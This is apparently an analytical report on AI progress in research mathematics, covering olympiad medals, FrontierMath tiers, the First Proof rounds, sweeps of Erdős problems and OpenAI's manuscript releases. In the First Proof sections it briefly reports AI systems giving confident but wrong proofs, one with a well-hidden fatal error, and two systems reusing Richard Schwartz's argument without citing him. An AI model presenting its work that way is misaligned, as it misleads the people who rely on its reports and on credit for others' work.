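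Forecasters may also have misjudged how much effort would go into these problems more than how hard they were. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report, puts the companies' spending on computation for these problems at tens of millions of dollars. A forecaster who knew exactly how hard the Riemann hypothesis was for AI, but did not expect spending on that scale, would still have predicted too late a date.

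The ranking was therefore badly wrong for famous, precisely stated problems in mathematics. The same error may not apply to other work, because a machine can check the answers to these problems. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, as Understanding AI suggests. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that deciding which questions matter remains human work, and Wolf and Hassabis never claimed that proofs of stated problems were out of reach. After the proof, Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express. Very few of the forecasts covered anything beyond stated problems. The AI Impacts item on publishable theorems comes closest, because it also requires the AI to think of the theorems.

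## Tests with known answers: olympiad proofs and research-level problem sets

A test with known answers can show how much harder one kind of problem is for AI than another, although it cannot yield a novel discovery. If years pass between AI's first olympiad medal and its first proof of a result from a mathematician's unpublished work, research problems are probably much harder for it than contest problems. If only months pass, either the two kinds are similarly difficult for AI or AI is improving very quickly.

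### Two routes to an olympiad medal

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs for six problems, three in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Graders award up to seven points for each problem. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems, reaching the level of a silver medallist.

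AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. It learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, explain:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into millions of formal statements. A bad translation does little harm, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving the statement that results.
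2. A neural network proposes the next steps of a proof, and a search program explores the most promising ones.
3. Lean checks the outcome. Successful proofs become training data, so the network improves and can prove harder statements.
4. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates a huge number of variants of the problem at hand, such as special cases and generalisations. It trains on these until it can prove the original.

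This last step counts as test-time compute even though it is training. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program derives everything that follows from them.

People first translated the 2024 olympiad problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. However, AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, so the systems matched a silver medallist in points but not in time.

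In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind took a different approach and reached gold with language models that read the problems as the pupils do, reasoned at length in ordinary language, and wrote proofs for people to grade. Both kept to the contest's time limits and scored 35 points, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed perfect scores for 2026. A company's claim is weaker evidence than a score from the coordinators, and a perfect score is only one problem better than the 2025 results.

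The switch from formal proofs to proofs in ordinary language complicates the checkability view. AlphaProof could learn from millions of attempts because Lean checked them automatically. Lean could not check the 2025 proofs, which were written in ordinary language, so winning gold did not require a formal checker at the contest. But developers can still train models on the many contest problems that have short final answers a program can check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published too little about their training to show how much their results depended on such problems.

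### FrontierMath and the lag between its tiers

FrontierMath is a set of harder problems built by the research institute Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), partly a memoir by one of the problem writers, describes the launch in late 2024 as a response to the olympiad silver medal. Tiers 1 to 3 contained about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to beginning graduate level. AI scored 2 percent at first, and the people involved did not expect scores above 5 percent for years. Within months, models scored between 10 and 25 percent.

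Epoch therefore commissioned Tier 4, whose problems a professional mathematician might work on personally or hand to an advanced postdoc. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, each answer had to be an exact number of at least 20 digits or so, which makes lucky guesses practically impossible. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that AI might take decades to solve some of the problems.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved three of its 48 problems (6.25 percent), according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the score as 98 percent. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100 percent in a run later that month, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects Epoch's data.

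| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best model at launch | 2% | |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | | 6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% (corrected set) |

Three estimates put Tier 4 about two to five months behind the lower tiers. GPT-5 scored close to 25 percent on the lower tiers in August 2025, and its score was still the best in September, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). A straight line between the October and March Tier 4 scores reaches 25 percent in late December, a lag of four to five months. At the 50 percent level, the lag is about two months, from GPT-5.4 Pro on the lower tiers in March to Google's AI co-mathematician on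 Tier 4 in May. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 12 points lower on Tier 4 than on the lower tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 scores were then rising by about five points a month, so the difference corresponds to about two and a half months.

None of these estimates is precise. With 48 problems, chance can move a score near 38 percent by about 14 points in either direction, so the third method is consistent with a lag of anywhere from zero to about five months. The AI co-mathematician also had an advantage, because Google did not limit how often the system could call its models or how much text they could write.

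Two things could distort these scores. First, OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which might have helped its models. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch kept secret, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On the lower tiers it did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI could see, but neither difference is statistically significant. Second, some problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a correction in January 2026, after staff found issues with two problems, one of them in the grading program. A wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, so part of the rise to 98 percent may come from the corrections, though hardly most of it.

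In autumn 2025, Epoch AI found that 57 percent of FrontierMath problems had been solved by at least one model on at least one run. It guessed that this share would stay below 70 percent however many times the same models were run. That may have been right, but newer models soon solved problems that none of the earlier ones had.

### First Proof

A FrontierMath answer is a number, but research mathematicians need proofs. A model can sometimes find a number by computing examples and spotting a pattern, without being able to prove that the pattern holds. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a project to test proofs directly. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas (smaller results needed on the way to a larger one). Each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less that had not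 appeared online. The team posted the proofs encrypted and released them about a week later. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that the deadline was short so that people without AI were unlikely to solve the questions in time. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, had needed more than a week to solve her own problem with a co-author.

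The organisers also tried the questions on two publicly available models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. On question 10, a model improved on the solution by the question's author, Tamara Kolda, who then found the main idea in an older paper. Most other attempts failed at the central difficulty. On question 3, for instance, the models gave a general-purpose method that the question's wording excluded as trivial.

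OpenAI claimed more for an internal model that it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six solutions were probably correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Within a week the company withdrew the solution to problem 2, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) claims five of the ten problems: 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Staff suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts. The score therefore reflects some expert help, and it is OpenAI's own estimate, based on expert feedback rather than formal grading.

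Google's system Aletheia released no solution for four of the ten problems, according to *RMA* (2026), so it solved at most six. It produced two versions for problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one as valid and the other as containing a well-hidden fatal error. Williams told Howlett that a model would produce a confident solution about 90 percent of the time, whether or not it was right. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some submissions almost impossible to check and sometimes had difficulty telling how much of the work people had done. Hairer had also accidentally leaked a sketch of his proof by leaving it on an old version of his website.

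For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that any competent specialist could fix the errors without a second review. The authors had tried their problems beforehand on several strong models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The scores therefore probably understate how AI would do on an ordinary selection of lemmas.

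ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems with a single prompt for each. The other three entrants were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine or check its outputs. ProofCouncil, by a team mostly from ETH Zürich, passed six and lost a seventh to a technical failure at OpenAI. A harness from UCLA passed five, and one from Princeton passed one. Together, the four entrants passed seven different problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that no single system achieved that score.

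The contributors had written down beforehand how hard they thought their problems were, and seven gave some indication of time. These assessments can be compared with the verdicts.

| Problem | Time, according to the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
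| 10, von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| 2, discrete geometry | Fairly quick with the author's earlier proof, perhaps years without it | 3 of 4 |

The time mathematicians spent on a problem poorly predicted whether AI could solve it. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth less than a week of full-time work, while two systems solved a problem that came out of months of effort by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy. Some of those months, however, went into finding out what to prove. Greene and McCoy had been working on a larger conjecture, and the AI systems received only the finished statement of one step.

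The closeness of a published proof was a better guide to whether the systems would succeed. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's earlier argument. Two of them did not cite him for it, although one of those two copied his terminology and labels. But ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 used a known tool in a new way and gave a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. On problem 3, about sums of random variables, ProofCouncil found a new family of cases. Like the other systems, though, it missed what the contributors considered the main idea, a link to an almost 40-year-old conjecture in combinatorics. The systems' broad knowledge of the literature did not help them connect distant fields in this case.

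In October 2026 a third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and deducted points for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and that GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. The MerLean harness solved four, although it also used GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's harness, Siege, solved three. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five problems. Every problem had at least one correct solution. The problems and the scoring differed from the second round, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model is only a rough measure of progress.

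Solving two more problems took much more computation. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's $36. For the second round, *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports roughly $350 per problem against $12. Even $350 is far less than weeks of a mathematician's time would cost, so price would rarely stop anyone from using AI on a lemma.

### What short lags imply about the difficulty distribution

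How many months AI takes to catch up on a harder kind of problem depends on both how much harder the problems are and how fast AI is improving. Comparing that lag with the time AI takes to get through one kind of problem cancels out the speed of improvement. AI took 14 months to go from solving 6 percent of Tier 4 problems to solving 98 percent, while Tier 4 trailed the lower tiers by perhaps two to five months. So difficulty varied much more within Tier 4 than between the tiers.

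GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the lower tiers and 38 percent on Tier 4. If the difficulty of the problems for AI follows a bell curve in both sets, and the curves are equally wide, these scores put the centres of the curves about 0.3 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen Tier 4 problem would then be harder for AI than a randomly chosen problem from the lower tiers about 59 percent of the time. The difference is presumably much larger for people, since the tiers were meant to separate student-level problems from small research projects.

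Results on problems that take a specialist between a few hours and a few weeks don't show the stall before research that the compute version of the far-end view predicts. OpenAI's internal model got about five First Proof lemmas right seven months after olympiad gold, and four months later a public model got passing grades on five harder ones under controlled conditions. The difficulty distribution seems to have no large gap in this range, though how much effective compute those months represent is a separate calculation.

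The third round of First Proof provides some evidence against the joint-arrival view. It included Humanize, a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Humanize solved none of the problems, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it about ten months behind. Epoch had measured a lag of roughly four months for open-weight models on general benchmarks. If that difference is real, the model was nearly as good as the leading models at ordinary tasks but not at research proofs. But one harness with one model is a small sample, and the harness itself may have been poor.

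Scores also depend heavily on which problems count as research-level. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) contains 398 challenges from theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the model that passed on half of First Proof's second round, but it proved 5.8 percent of these challenges in a single run and 13.8 percent in at least one of ten. It wrote about 19,000 tokens per attempt, against about 47,000 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof, but that probably explains only part of the difference in scores. So the lack of a gap between FrontierMath's tiers doesn't mean that AI will soon solve every problem beyond them. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 percent of 68 problems that were still open when Adamczewski and Bloom selected them for *FrontierMath Erdős* based on interest and difficulty.

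### Solvable, short and chosen by somebody else

Unlike the open problems, every olympiad, FrontierMath and First Proof problem had already been solved. This difference has little to do with how advanced the mathematics is. A solver who knows that a solution exists can keep trying, whereas a researcher has to decide whether a failed attempt means that the idea was wrong, that the statement is false, or that nobody can prove it with current methods. In February, the First Proof organisers even told the models that each question had an answer. They did not always reveal whether the answer was yes or no, and this mattered in the second round, when Princeton's system spent its attempts at problems 1 and 8 trying to prove false statements.

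Entrants also knew that each problem had a short proof, because the organisers limited the human solutions to roughly five, eight and then 12 pages. They set the first round's limit because of the technical limits of public AI systems. Most of the first round's questions were steps in larger works, and Abouzaid and colleagues judged the main results of those works to be beyond the AI systems of February 2026. Referees in June noticed that the AI proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A 100-page proof has more of these hard steps, and one false step can ruin the rest.

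The most important limit is that people had chosen the questions. Abouzaid and colleagues point to the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. He first needed William Thurston's new way of thinking about three-dimensional spaces and Richard Hamilton's process for gradually smoothing them out. First Proof tests only the last stage, after somebody has supplied the question and the framework. By June the organisers still had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

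## Open problems attempted in bulk

Solving an open problem is better evidence about discovery than solving a First Proof lemma, but we can learn little from one success about how difficulty is distributed. If AI solves one of two famous problems it tries, such problems may well be within its reach, but one solved out of 2,000 is probably an exception. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Calculating a success rate requires counting both, and ideally someone should fix the list of problems before the attempts begin.

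### From forgotten papers to new proofs

The open problems that AI systems have attempted most systematically come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed problems throughout his life and sometimes offered cash prizes for solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. On 31 October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them as open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). "Open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. Some of the 685 had already been solved in papers that nobody had connected with them.

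That October, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed. Finding the papers was useful, since they were scattered and often used different terminology, but none of the ten solutions was a novel discovery.

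New proofs followed within three months. Problem 728, solved in January 2026, is whether a!·b! can divide n!·(a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n, with a and b both a fair fraction of n. GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof that this happens infinitely often, and Harmonic's Aristotle system wrote it in Lean. The proof turns the question into one about binomial coefficients and applies Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century theorem that the power of a prime dividing such a coefficient equals the number of carries in a certain addition. A counting argument then shows that some number produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

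Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the solution was new, but the problem was minor and could be solved with known methods. Another problem from the same month, number 397, turned out to have been on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. An AI system can therefore work out a proof on its own without discovering anything new, because the answer was published years earlier.

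Tao started a public wiki that sorts these cases into solutions found in the literature, partial results, work by people and AI together, and full solutions by AI. It also records when a later search finds an earlier proof, which means the result wasn't new. In mid-January 2026 the wiki listed eight problems on which AI had made substantial progress on its own, and six more on which it had found earlier work and built on it. According to the wiki, the problems range from extremely hard ones to many that hardly anyone has tried, and people seldom report failures. Dividing the number of entries by the number of open problems therefore doesn't give a success rate.

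The number of open problems on Bloom's site is also a poor measure of progress. It fell only from 685 to 652 between October 2025 and August 2026, but Bloom kept adding problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that claim AI-assisted solutions, mentions problem 1,217. If the numbering has no gaps, the number of problems not marked open rose by at least 145. Some of these were solved by people, some had solutions in old papers, and some were already solved when Bloom added them.

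### Sweeps that count the failures

In early 2026 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its system for writing proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems marked open. An AI checker discarded most of the answers, and mathematicians reached a verdict on 200 of the rest. According to Google DeepMind's paper, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a different reading, which often made the problem trivial.

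*From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 include solutions found in the literature as well as new ones. Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved on its own, or 0.6 percent of the 700. Mathematicians had to judge 50 answers for each new solution. The DeepMind team concluded that the problems it dealt with had stayed open because they were obscure, which is a reason not to treat even the 0.6 percent as a success rate on serious research problems.

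Formal proofs remove most of this checking. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It settled nine (2.5 percent), from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. For problem 741, for instance, the answer depends on which definition of "density" Erdős intended, which Lean can't check. The system disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and the claim for a third is still open.

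FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, is a much harder test. Bloom chose the most interesting and apparently most difficult of the 652 problems still open in August. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The set has 68 conjectures from 65 problems, each written as a Lean statement that the AI has to prove or disprove. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

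A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (2.9 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model settled five conjectures (7.4 percent), for more than $220,000 in computation.

The oldest of the five is problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take n different whole numbers, none larger than N, such that no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, and with them N is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. It did so in the benchmark run itself, but at a cost of $405, so Epoch counted the result only among the additional attempts. (Epoch had metered the model at about half its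 eventual price, and so had given it more than $300 to spend.)

The 2.9 percent rate is for one attempt on a fixed budget and is the only one that allows a fair comparison between models. The 7.4 percent rate is the share of conjectures settled in at least one attempt when money was barely a constraint. GPT-6 Astra settled problem 74 in six of six attempts, problem 126 in four of four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. These fractions add up to about 3.2 conjectures, so one typical attempt at every conjecture would settle about 4.7 percent of them.

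The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other models comes mainly from the repeated attempts, since luck could easily produce a difference of two successes against none. On problems 74 and 126, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eight attempts after the benchmark run. The other four models each tried both problems once and failed every time. Those four models had been released only months before, so the two problems went from unsolved to reliably solvable within a few months.

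### The 63 conjectures that no attempt settled

Bad luck probably explains few of the failures on the remaining conjectures. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five each, and all failed. If some of these problems are like 548 and 571, with about a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, three attempts would settle about 70 percent of them. Since Epoch found two such problems, it probably missed only about one more. So more attempts of the same kind would not settle many of the 63, although much larger budgets might.

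The failures don't show how close the models are to settling the conjectures, because an attempt that was one idea short and an attempt that made no progress both score zero. Today's scores are consistent with the next model settling ten of the 63 or none. Estimating how close the models are would require partial credit or a series of models with gradually rising scores, but four of the five models scored zero.

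Some failures may not be mathematical either. A model might find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget, especially if it relies on standard theorems missing from the Lean library. Adamczewski and Bloom think the scores may therefore substantially underestimate the models' ability. The rules also give no credit for showing that a conjecture implies another famous open problem, though mathematicians would value such a result. And a conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

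Bloom's selection also works against the models, because he chose only from problems that were still open. AI had already settled problem 90 (the unit distance conjecture) and problems 146 and 183, all well known in their fields, so the set excludes them. Adding these three would raise the count from five of 68 to eight of 71, or 11 percent. That is not a proper rate, because it adds known successes without the accompanying failures, but it shows how much a benchmark of open problems can understate what AI has done. Each success will also make the remaining set harder.

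The sweep shows most clearly that problems an expert considers worth a good paper vary widely in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra settled problem 74 every time, once for only $47, and made no progress on most of the others at several times the cost. If these problems were all about equally hard for AI, its successes should have been spread over many more of them. The far-end view is therefore wrong if it means that all good open problems are beyond current systems, though it could still be right about most of them.

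### OpenAI's ten results of August

The largest collections of new results come from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. On 1 August 2026 it released ten results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said that for each problem, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The results include upper bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras, and solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also wrote a Lean proof for each result.

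OpenAI formalised all ten solutions but did not publish how many problems it had tried. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000 in total, or $200 each, which covers only the successful searches. The programmer Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each solution, but he noticed that the number of failures was missing. If OpenAI spent $200 on each of 20 problems, each solution cost $400. If it tried 500, each cost $10,000, about what Adamczewski and Bloom estimate from their 3 percent success rate. The ten results fit either case, so they show that AI can solve some long-standing problems but not how many.

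### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 "families" of related results and said it had given its internal model about 4,000 problems. Dividing families by problems gives a rough rate of 9.3 percent.

That number could understate or overstate the success rate. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more problems than the release contains. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company claims either solutions or significant progress, so some families leave their problem open. It is also unclear whether each family corresponds to one problem.

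A bigger difficulty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which 4,000 problems it tried. Some are so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected that the model posed problems itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release contains some evidence about choosing questions, which the Erdős sweeps cannot provide. But the 9.3 percent would mean even less, because the model could have chosen problems it was likely to solve.

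The checking is incomplete too. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository, and a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. If the 42 percent applies evenly across the families, about 156 of them have a formal proof, or 4 percent of the problems posed. The share of problems with a correct new result is then probably between 4 and 9 percent, provided that the Lean statements match the manuscripts' claims and the results are new.

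OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on that argument, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims or citations in others. These 17 are 2.4 percent of the manuscripts, but that figure reflects only the errors found in a day and is weak evidence of the error rate.

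Other checks suggest that the true rate is higher. Liu reports that OSVerify, a program he helped build to find errors in proofs written in ordinary language, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. But many mistakes in mathematics papers are harmless, and developers have a reason to make their own tools look good. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

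Judging whether a result was worth having takes longer. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If seven in 30 were typical, about 170 of the 722 manuscripts would interest a specialist, though one reader's taste is weak evidence for that. The others could still be correct and new, but the 9.3 percent includes results that nobody has yet judged worthwhile.

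OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, and it said the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. By that account, the October results would have taken much less computation than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took a large group of agents. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until people outside the company can use the model and repeat the results.

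| Sweep | Problems attempted | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 700 marked open | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements | 9 statements | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt | 68 selected as hard | 2 | 2.9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 selected as hard | 5 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000, chosen by OpenAI | 372 families, partly unverified | At most 9.3% if each family is one solved problem |

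The shares don't form a trend line, because each sweep used different problems and a different standard of success. The first sweep and FrontierMath Erdős are still worth comparing. Aletheia found new solutions to 0.6 percent of its 700 problems, many of which were easy. About eight months later, GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate on problems that Bloom had picked for their difficulty. Different budgets and methods may explain part of the increase, but the easier list should have favoured Aletheia.

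### Neglected problems and well-studied ones

A sceptic can argue that many of these problems were still open because few people had worked on them. Out of several hundred open problems, some will be easy but will never have had a competent person spend a week on them. An AI system that tries them all will solve those and fail at the rest. The solved problems will look like research breakthroughs because they had been open for 50 years, but a problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty if people stopped thinking about it after the first year.

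This explanation is largely right for the early results. Bloom objected to using his list as a benchmark, partly because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure until his website made them popular, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

The explanation does not fit the later results well. Problems 90, 146 and 183 had each drawn numerous papers and partial results, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of these problems a watershed. The solution to problem 90 used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). FrontierMath Erdős is a better test of the objection than any of these, because Bloom chose the problems before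 the attempts, so nobody could pick the easy ones afterwards. GPT-6 Astra still settled some that had occupied mathematicians for decades.

A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that even a well-studied problem may have a simple solution that everybody missed. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this is possible, since a small change to existing methods may be enough to solve a famous problem. Like the reply that a solved problem was close to the training data, this claim is untestable unless experts compare the solutions with earlier work and judge how much is new. Experts have barely started doing this for the five FrontierMath Erdős solutions. Bloom did observe that problem 74 has an elementary proof, and that GPT-6 Astra's six solutions to it contain three different arguments. Because the model found three separate solutions, each in less than a day, the problem was probably easier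 than its history suggested.

Even famous problems may be neglected in one way, because mathematicians who believe a conjecture spend most of their time trying to prove it and may hardly look for a counterexample. In problem 74, Erdős and his co-authors expected a certain kind of graph to exist, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it doesn't. The answers to problem 1 and the unit distance problem were also the opposite of what Erdős had conjectured. An AI system that seriously tries both possible answers has an advantage on such problems that has little to do with depth. But problems 126, 548 and 571 went the way Erdős expected, so this can't be the whole explanation.

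Human attention can also make a problem easier for AI. Decades of papers leave partial results and techniques that a model can combine, whereas a forgotten problem has only its statement. Liu reports that after the August release, researchers raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. If a model did use such work, the result would still be new to the literature, but people would have made part of the discovery. The amount of earlier work on a problem is therefore an ambiguous sign of how hard it is for AI. Extensive work shows that experts failed to solve the problem, but it may also supply most of what a solution needs.

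## Case reports of famous problems

A success rate measures how often AI settles open problems, but it shows little about what kind of discovery each solution is. To learn that, specialists have to read each proof and determine what people supplied, which earlier work it extends, and whether any of its ideas are new. They have begun to do this for AI results from 2026 on four famous problems: the unit distance problem, the Navier–Stokes equations, Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis.

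### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid, with one unit equal to √65 grid steps, gives about 8n. Because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49), almost every point in this grid has 16 others at distance one. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, so the count grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better than these grids.

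On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. Because the conjecture is about how fast the count grows as n increases, a disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements, not a single drawing of points, and a proof that their counts grow fast enough. It doesn't have to find the true growth rate, which a 1984 theorem showed is at most n^(4/3).

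People posed the question, and the main ideas came from a distant branch of mathematics. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can connect distant fields when given a question, but not that it can build new theory, because the theory already existed in that branch.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem has four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever. Under C and D, some smooth outside force makes a flow break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, which leaves A and B open.

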